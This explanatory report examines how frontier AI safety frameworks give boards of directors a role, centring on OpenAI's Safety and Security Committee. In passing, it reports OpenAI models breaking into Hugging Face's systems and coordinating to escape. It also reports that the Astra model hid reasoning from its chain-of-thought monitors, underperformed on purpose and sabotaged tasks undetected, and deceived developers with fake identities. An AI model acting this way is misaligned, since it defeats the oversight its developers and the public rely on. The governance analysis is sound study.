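# How frontier AI safety frameworks involve boards of directors

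## What a board does and how a safety framework can involve it

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable AI models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and how it responds to the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google (a subsidiary of Alphabet) have each published one. Each company answers to a board of directors, which legally oversees it and appoints and removes its chief executive. Some frameworks never mention the board, while under others it receives reports, and under a few it has a vote.

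### Frontier safety frameworks

The research nonprofit METR proposed the idea of a safety framework. Anthropic adopted the first one in September 2023, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI followed within months. Most frameworks are based on thresholds. A company picks a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, usually through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or AI systems that escape human control, and determines which capabilities would make each one more likely.

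The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all five companies belong, describes two kinds of threshold that companies apply in sequence. A model crosses the first, an "enabling capability" threshold, when it could help someone cause extreme harm if the company released it without extra safeguards. The company then adds safeguards and applies the second threshold to decide whether the protected model is acceptable to release or train further. METR quotes OpenAI's definition of the "High" level in biology, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

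Tests can show a good deal about what a model can do, but someone still has to decide how much safety is sufficient. The baseline for measuring risk is also open to argument. A company can use a fixed point in the past, or it can use marginal risk analysis to argue that its model adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the marginal approach may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in the level of danger that everyone tolerates.

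Frameworks spread after an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by 16 companies, including the five. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies also promised to develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks", to assign roles and resources, and to tell the public how they do this, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The text doesn't mention boards of directors, so a company could meet the commitments by naming a few executives, as several did.

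By December 2025, METR counted four more signatories and twelve published frameworks. All twelve had provisions on accountability, though only nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development. "Accountability" here covers anything from an anonymous complaints channel to a decision by directors.

In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Prize winner, welcomed the Seoul promises but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Since then, California has passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and to describe in it the internal governance practices that ensure they carry it out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses boards more directly. Companies that sign it agree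 to give responsibility for overseeing severe risks to "the management body in its supervisory function", which in most companies means the board, or to another suitable independent body.

Even when a framework provides for board oversight, it matters which board is involved. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet the Californian and European rules, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, exercise this oversight for EU purposes.

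### Directors and executives

Executives run a company from day to day, and directors oversee them. Directors approve strategy and large transactions, judge the chief executive's performance and find a replacement when they need one. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, usually every year. Microsoft, on its *Corporate Governance* page, lists chief-executive evaluation, succession planning and risk oversight among the matters its governance framework covers, and says the aim is a board able "to make decisions independent of management".

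A chief executive normally sits on the board, and founders or other senior managers may too. An independent director doesn't work for the company and has no other tie to it, such as a consulting contract, that would compromise their judgment. Nasdaq, where Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are listed, requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards.

A board does much of its detailed work in committees, which are groups of directors assigned a subject such as auditing or executive pay. A written charter sets out each committee's subject and powers, including whether it can act by itself or must make a recommendation to the full board. If a charter includes AI safety, particular directors are responsible for asking about it. Otherwise, it comes up only when somebody thinks to put it on the agenda.

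Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. This unusual legal form is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. If they hold back a lucrative model for the public's sake, they can defend that choice as part of their job. However, the law lets directors decide how to strike this balance, and the public gets no vote. Directors of ordinary corporations can also justify delaying a dangerous product, since courts give them wide latitude over business decisions and they can cite the risk of lawsuits and lost customers.

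### Five degrees of involvement

A framework can involve the board to five different degrees. The Amazon and Magic examples below come from METR's excerpts. The Anthropic examples come from the July 2026 version of the company's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026). The OpenAI example comes from a report on its voluntary commitments, in which OpenAI (2025) described the powers of its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

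| Degree | What directors can expect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not named | Nothing | Amazon's testers report a model that crosses a threshold to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders decide whether to launch it. |
| Informed | News of findings or decisions | At Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, a staff member reports to the board every quarter on how the models score against the thresholds. |
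| Consulted | A chance to give their view on a choice that others make | Anthropic consults its board when it selects outside experts to review its risk assessments. |
| Must approve | A vote without which the decision can't go ahead | Anthropic's board must approve a risk assessment if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to proceed. |
| Can stop | Power to halt or reverse a decision on their own initiative | OpenAI's SSC can delay a model's release until the company has resolved safety concerns. |

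Each degree of involvement describes the board's part in one kind of decision, so a company may appear at several. Anthropic's board, for example, must approve some risk assessments, but usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide and then inform the board.

Requiring board approval and giving the board a power to stop a release each have an advantage, so the table is not a simple ranking. A release that needs approval cannot go ahead if the board does nothing, whereas one that the board can only stop will go ahead unless a director notices the problem and persuades colleagues to act. But a company usually asks for approval only on occasions it has listed in advance, while a power to stop can be used against a danger that nobody foresaw.

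A framework's wording can also mislead readers about the board's role. Microsoft describes its framework as subject to "board oversight", but executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on a model, and the passages METR quotes don't require a report to directors or give them a vote. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, an Emirati company, is made up of four of the company's managers and is not a board of directors. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision on AI risks, but only on those that a working group has decided to raise.

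The OpenAI example may become outdated, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

None of the five degrees reduces the general power that every board has. Amazon's framework gives its directors no role, but they could still order the company to hold back a model and dismiss a chief executive who refused. A role in the framework matters mostly because directors can only use their power in time if they know of a reason to use it. It also matters because dismissal is so drastic that few boards would resort to it over one disputed test result.

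The provision in OpenAI's framework that the board "may reverse a decision" adds little, since the directors could do that anyway. The right of the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to review decisions and require reports from the company's leadership probably matters more. Its authority to delay a release probably does too, because it lets a few directors act before the full board has decided.

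### Three questions for every company

The degrees describe a board's formal powers. How much influence those powers give the board at a given company depends partly on what information reaches it, whether that information arrives before or after the decision, and who chooses the directors.

The board may receive the full evidence, a summary or just the outcome. Anthropic's directors receive the risk assessment along with comments from the staff who reviewed it, so they can see internal disagreements that a one-page recommendation would leave out.

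A board can do more with safety information if it receives it before a model launches. A director who reads an alarming assessment before launch need only ask for a delay. After launch, the director can still press for the model's withdrawal, but by then customers have built products on it, and if the company has let people download the model, it cannot recall those copies. Some dangers arise even earlier, when a company is training a model or using it internally, and a board that hears only about public releases will miss them.

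The choice of directors matters because whoever can replace a board can eventually get around its veto. Even a strong formal power may restrain very little if the directors who hold it owe their seats to the chief executive. At many companies, ordinary shareholders have the power to replace directors. At Alphabet, the founders' shares carry extra votes. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business.

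### Why a board might restrain management, and why it might not

One reason to expect restraint from a board is that its independent directors have much less at stake in a launch date than an executive who has spent a year on the model, and whose bonus, reputation and team morale depend on that date. In most companies, independent directors also don't report to the chief executive. The law gives directors a further reason for restraint. Their duty of oversight requires a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks, and shareholders can sue directors who make none. An AI developer's directors would struggle to argue that catastrophic misuse of its main product was not a central risk. Board review may also improve the staff's work, since people who know that outsiders to the project will read their reasoning have cause to write it down properly.

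However, directors work part-time. Most have other jobs, and boards typically meet only a few times a year. Few directors could scrutinize a technical evaluation without help. Developers also release models too often for quarterly meetings to keep up.

Directors also depend on management for nearly everything they know. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that reviews risk findings, so anything the SSC learns from that group comes through people executives chose. Executives can also be wrong about their own models, and even a well-drafted reporting line can't give the board information that management lacks. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated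 what the model could do. As a partial remedy, signatories to the EU code agree to have internal and, where appropriate, external reviewers give the supervisory body their own assurance that the company's risk controls are adequate.

Financial incentives are a harder problem. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders tend to gain from a launch. A delay costs the company measurable revenue and may send customers to a competitor, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares. Appointing independent directors doesn't fully remove the conflict, because listed companies commonly pay outside directors partly in stock, so they also lose money if a postponement lowers the share price.

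## OpenAI: the powers of the board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI tries to keep shareholders' interests out of safety decisions by placing its safety committee outside the business. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose directors owe their duties to a charitable mission. The committee can halt a model's release. However, most Foundation directors also sit on the board of the business, and the committee relies on executives for much of its information.

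### From advisory group to independent committee

OpenAI's board set up the SSC in May 2024. Its members were four directors (Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company whose safety decisions they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

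Two more directors joined during the review: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment in August. In September the committee recommended independent governance of safety and security, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed.

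In the same announcement, OpenAI said the SSC would, "along with the full board", have the power to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. This wording leaves it unclear whether the committee's four members could order a delay themselves or would need the rest of the board to agree. OpenAI also did not specify who would judge when it had done enough to address a concern.

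Company leaders would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for "major model releases", and it would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. It would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams, so that it wouldn't hear only from senior executives. OpenAI also planned a new framework with clear criteria for launches and promised that the SSC would approve it.

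### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, whose latest published version dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, still refers to that version when classifying a new model, Astra.

The framework applies when a model could plausibly cross a capability threshold for which OpenAI has not yet prepared safeguards. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release and some agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that only its own staff will use. OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the "Critical" level, which is above "High", needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

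Staff begin with automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the SAG needs more evidence, it can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behavior.

When a model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur, the protections against each route, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards or propose stricter conditions. It commits to making any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

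The chief executive or their designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. Leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without hearing it, since the framework explicitly denies the group any ability to "filibuster".

OpenAI's leadership will give the SSC "visibility into processes", and the SSC can review decisions and require reports, but there is no timetable for any of this. Leadership does not have to show the SSC a Capabilities Report before launch, or tell it after rejecting the SAG's advice. The briefings that OpenAI promised in 2024 partly fill this gap, but only for "major" releases, a term the company did not define.

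The framework gives the full board the power to reverse a decision and does not name the Safety and Security Committee as having that power. A reader of this document alone would conclude that the committee can examine a launch decision but must ask the board to change it. OpenAI's later agreement with California's attorney general gives the committee its own power to halt a release.

OpenAI's framework sets out no specific step for directors in some decisions that could weaken the company's safeguards. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase and stays more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's board must approve some decisions based on this kind of reasoning, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent requirement.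 For changes to the framework, as for launches, the SAG makes a recommendation and leadership decides.

### What changed after the 2023 version

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) labeled a beta, let the board overrule the chief executive. The current version still does, in almost identical wording. The larger change is in what directors receive without asking.

| | December 2023 beta | April 2025 version |
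|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate |
| Power to reverse it | Full board | Full board |
| Routine reporting | Staff send the board a monthly risk report | No schedule |
| Individual cases | The SAG's chair shares each case with the board when sending it to leadership | The SSC can review decisions and require reports |
| Choice of SAG members | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
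| Outside checks | Independent auditors check evaluations, and the board can request an audit | OpenAI uses outside evaluators if it thinks a launch warrants them and they are available |

Directors would see a case at about the same time as the chief executive under the beta, but under the current version the SSC may have to ask for it, which it can do only if it knows the case exists. OpenAI's list of key changes in 2025 describes the governance edits as a clarification and does not mention the end of the monthly report.

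In practice, the SSC may still receive at least as much reporting as before, because the regular reports that OpenAI promised in September 2024 could have replaced the monthly report. But OpenAI made that promise in a web announcement and did not include it in the April 2025 framework.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, adds little to the committee's role. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and refers readers to it for details of how the company governs deployment. OpenAI must present material updates of the newer framework to the SSC and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The committee's involvement in these changes is therefore at the "informed" degree, since it has no vote and OpenAI's legal staff run the process.

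The two frameworks also define a catastrophe differently. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI therefore assesses a wider range of dangers for legal purposes, but the newer framework does not require anyone to report those findings to the SSC.

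### The terms of the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity. It later built a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. When it proposed to end that control, the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Both are responsible for supervising charities in their states. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

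Under pressure from California and Delaware, OpenAI changed the plan. The business would become a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. In a memorandum signed with OpenAI in October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object, and Delaware published its own list of commitments the next day.

The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them. It holds these rights through a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. When safety or security is at issue, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than the balancing that a public benefit corporation usually requires. The memorandum does not define a safety issue, however. A launch date can raise both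 safety and commercial questions, and directors would presumably have to decide for themselves which rule applied.

Both states also required the SSC to remain a committee of the Foundation. A committee of one corporation's board has no automatic authority over another corporation, so California relied on a contract in which the business gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

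The phrase could mean that OpenAI needs the committee's consent before every significant launch. But the memorandum also describes the right as "consistent with current practice", and OpenAI's published practice was that leadership decided on launches and the committee could delay them. If the contract only preserves that practice, a launch goes ahead unless the committee objects. The contract's exact wording would show which reading is correct, but the memorandum requires OpenAI only to give it to the attorney general, not to publish it.

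The power to stop a release is much clearer. According to the Delaware announcement, the SSC can require mitigation measures, including a halt, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee does not have to show that a model has broken the rules in the Preparedness Framework. It could object to a model's skill at political persuasion, for instance, although OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025. The committee also does not need the full board's agreement, since both states assign the power to the SSC itself.

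The SSC's power to stop OpenAI from training a model or using one internally is less certain. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", and a pause in training could count as a mitigation measure. But neither state mentions halting anything other than a release.

Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI can no longer change those powers quietly, because it has made commitments about them to two state governments.

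In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not for Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, called the settlement a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It pointed in particular to the power to halt a release and the rule that directors put the mission first in safety decisions.

### Directors who sit on both boards

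The SSC's chair, Kolter, is the only member who has to stay off the board of the business. He can attend all of its board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they see on safety and security. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reported that, at the time of the restructuring, he was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the board of the business, so his three colleagues on the SSC held seats on both.

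The states asked for slightly more separation within a year. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the SSC, to stay off the board of the business. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a new director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. If "current" meant people who were already directors in 2025, one of them should have left the business's board instead. But the *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by critics, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline.

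By their count, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. This weakens the Foundation's right to dismiss the business's directors, because most of those voting would be judging their own performance. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign against the restructuring, made this objection to Obsolete when the overlap was nearly complete. The memorandum's remedy is annual training for directors who sit on both boards, provided by outside lawyers and the business's compliance chief.

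The overlap could also affect the SSC. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, and neither state's published terms fix the SSC's size, require technical expertise or exclude executives, though the chair can't be a director of the business. OpenAI described the SSC as independent in 2024, but the Foundation's board could probably replace most members of a troublesome committee without changing the committee's formal authority.

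Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the Foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023. But he was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

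### What the attorneys general can check and enforce

The attorneys general receive notice when OpenAI changes the structure, but not when the SSC uses its powers.

| Event | What OpenAI owes the attorneys general |
|---|---|
| A material change to the SSC's authority | Advance notice to California, with no minimum period |
| The contract giving the SSC its approval right, or a material amendment to it | A prompt copy to California |
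| A change of control, a new mission, weaker Foundation rights over the business or a move of headquarters out of California | At least 21 days' written notice to California before the Foundation consents |
| A significant change in corporate governance | Advance notice to Delaware |
| The SSC halts a release, or decides not to | No specific notice |

When the 21-day rule applies, California can hire experts to review a material transaction and charge reasonable costs to the Foundation. The memorandum has no such provision for changes to the SSC's authority, even though judging them might require considerable technical knowledge.

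The California attorney general's staff can also question OpenAI in person. Senior managers of the business must be available every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The staff could ask about a particular model at these meetings, but the memorandum does not require SSC members to attend, so the answers might again come from management.

If OpenAI breaks the terms of its memorandum with California, the state can go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which both sides accepted as the forum for disputes. The memorandum lists no penalties, but OpenAI can't withdraw from it without the state's written consent. California also made the agreement conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it and reserved its other legal rights. The memorandum's terms apply only to California's attorney general and OpenAI, so employees, investors and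 the public have no clear right to enforce them. Delaware imposed its commitments as a condition of not objecting, and its attorney general promised to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities.

The Foundation could presumably sue under its contract with the business if the business ignored an order from the SSC. Unless the SSC can bring such a case alone, the Foundation's board would have to decide whether to sue, and nine of its eleven members are also directors of the business.

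The attorneys general can insist that the committee keep its power, but would find it much harder to make the committee use it. A committee that approved every model without scrutiny would not obviously break any of the terms about its authority. To challenge such a committee, an attorney general would have to argue that its members had neglected their duties to the mission, and would need evidence of what they had known.

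### What the committee knows and what the public can learn

The SSC is better equipped than most board committees to question a technical report. Kolter researches the safety and robustness of machine-learning systems, and Christiano came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They can tell when an evaluation is weak, but they rely on others to show it to them.

Executives have considerable control over the evidence the SSC receives. They choose the SAG's members, and the Preparedness Framework does not require them to consult the SSC before reorganizing the teams that carry out evaluations. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and insists that the team still exists. Kolter's right to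 see what the directors of the business see is only a partial safeguard, since those directors also depend on management for information.

The California memorandum requires the business to give the Foundation reasonable access, free of charge, to its research, models and employees when the Foundation needs them for its mission. This could give the committee a more independent view, because the Foundation could have its own experts test a model before release instead of relying on a summary from the business. But the Foundation's full board decides any dispute over what access is reasonable, so the SSC might need the support of directors who also sit on the board of the business.

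Outsiders learn very little about what the committee does with its information. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying the model, though it can redact or summarize them. It has made no similar promise about the SSC's reasons. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level, describes new security controls and a pause in some internal work. It does not mention the SSC or the board, so readers can't tell whether the committee demanded those measures, approved them or heard about them afterwards. The business must also publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission, but the memorandum does not require the report to say what the SSC reviewed or whether the committee held back a model.

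## OpenAI: what its board and committee have done

OpenAI's nonprofit board has publicly used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one major model and withheld another over safety concerns. Managers explained those decisions to the public, and what the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) contributed mostly has to be inferred.

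### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members removed Altman. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and the other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work for the company. The four said that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board and that this had hindered its work, but they did not cite a dangerous model or a particular decision. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, attributes the dismissal to internal divisions and writes that it made more people aware of concerns that OpenAI was straying from its mission.

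The directors were within their rights to remove Altman. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and OpenAI's investors had no seats on its board. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, one of those directors, signed their letter. Many employees had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to outside investors. If the directors had refused, they might have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

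Nobody overruled the board in a legal sense. Employees and investors simply made its decision too expensive to keep.

The SSC might have more success using its power to halt a release. Delaying one model doesn't force employees to choose between their chief executive and the board. The committee could also support its demand with test results, whereas the directors in 2023 gave the staff very little to persuade them. But a long halt would cost employees and investors money too, and any director considering one knows what happened to the majority that removed Altman. D'Angelo, who was part of that majority, kept his seat and later became one of the SSC's first members.

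### The review of o1

In its September 2024 announcement making the SSC independent, OpenAI also described the committee's review of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The SSC reviewed the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of the model's safety evaluations. The full board also reviewed the safety assessment.

OpenAI's description of the review shows only that the committee was informed. OpenAI did not report what the directors concluded, whether they asked for any changes, or whether they finished before the launch. It had released a preview version of o1 four days before the announcement.

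The reviewers may not have been independent, either. OpenAI wrote that the SSC "will become" an independent committee, which suggests that the o1 review happened while Altman and five senior employees were still members. If so, Altman, who makes the final decision on launches as chief executive, also helped review o1.

### Oversight of the 2026 incidents

In the public evidence for 2026, OpenAI described a role for the SSC in one matter, and managers or spokespeople explained most of the others.

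| Event in 2026 | Who spoke for OpenAI | Stated role of the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Hugging Face incident, July | A spokesperson | Oversees the review |
| Pauses in training, announced in August | Mia Glaese, a safety lead | None in OpenAI's September account |
| Reorganization of preparedness work, reported in August | A spokesperson | None in the spokesperson's statement |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Greg Brockman, president | None in the safety announcement |
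| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None in Jain's explanation, as the press reported it |
| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Not established | Not established |

During tests in 2026, OpenAI models repeatedly entered outside organizations' systems. After the best-known case, at Hugging Face, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was conducting a review with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI said it would publish a technical report when the review was complete but gave no date.

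This is the clearest public sign that the SSC was active that year. It does not show whether the committee ordered the review, chose the advisers or could require changes to the report.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the nonprofit must answer for the incident. Employees had to decide how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when they discovered that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume training. The group points out that these are safety decisions, and safety is the one area where the nonprofit kept total control after the 2025 restructuring.

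That is a good argument about responsibility, but it doesn't establish that any SSC member knew of these choices when employees made them. Either members knew and share the blame for the result, or the company failed to keep them informed. The committee is therefore overseeing an inquiry that could find fault with its own work. Outside advisers may make up for this, depending on who chose them and whether they can publish a dissent.

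### The pauses in training

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Later that month it disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes Glaese as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

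OpenAI said on September 1 that it had used the two weeks to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. On August 28 it restarted a large run under new safety and security requirements but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

The Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development of Critical models could explain part of this. But OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident and concluded only later that Astra was at the Critical level. So someone seems to have chosen to stop before the framework clearly required it, and someone later judged that training could resume. OpenAI writes that "we" made both decisions.

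If the SSC made or prompted the decisions to stop training, its influence extends further than the published terms clearly guarantee, since those mention halting a release but not a training run. Management could also have acted on its own, because an executive whose models have just broken into another company's systems has plenty of reasons to stop training.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

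OpenAI denied the Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team. Explaining who was now in charge of the work, a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Despite the dispute, both accounts describe senior staff taking responsibility for separate subjects, and the Financial Times reported that these people work within existing teams. Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team now "holds the whole picture". OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does, or at least that the leaders who each see part of it report to her.

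Whether someone still combines the separate findings matters more to the SSC than whether a team of that name survives. The biology and cybersecurity specialists might each find a model acceptable even though their results together justify a delay. The Safety Advisory Group or Jain could combine the findings, but in either case the committee would get its overall view from management. The spokesperson did not say whether OpenAI had consulted the committee about the change.

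### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks that exploited them. The company still believed its safeguards met the framework's standard for release. It planned to initially limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

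OpenAI launched the model two days later. Brockman called it a "generational leap" at a briefing and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI does not mention the SSC in the September 1 post, the launch-day safety announcement or the opening sections of the system card, the technical document that reports a model's test results. Under OpenAI's 2024 promise, management should have briefed the committee on a release this large. It is reasonable to assume that management did so, but these documents do not confirm it.

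Directors had plenty to debate in the test results. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. OpenAI also ran a "honeypot" test, which gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

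But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misbehavior, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI gave more weight to Astra's better behavior and released it with extra monitoring. A more cautious committee could have asked the company to fix the monitoring problem first.

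Later evidence raised doubts about the decision. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on September 9 the company added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. These attacks included using fake identities to deceive software developers.

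Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behavior concerning because Astra also attacked targets that it had described as real. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports both the findings and Kirk's response. If the SSC relied on OpenAI's tests before the launch, it saw more reassuring results than the institute later published.

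### Paul Christiano joins the committee

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC on September 9, six days after the launch. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said the official was joining the boards of both OpenAI and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation announced him only as a non-voting observer at the business. He can therefore follow the business board's discussions without being responsible for its commercial decisions. He also appears to be keeping his job as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

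The Foundation welcomed Christiano as an "independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these numbers are his subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

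Christiano's argument begins with AI that can do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate this research fully within 18 months, and he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. The automated researchers could then build better ones, and he believed this feedback might be strong enough to overcome limits such as a shortage of computing power. Six months of it could improve algorithms more than the field has since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

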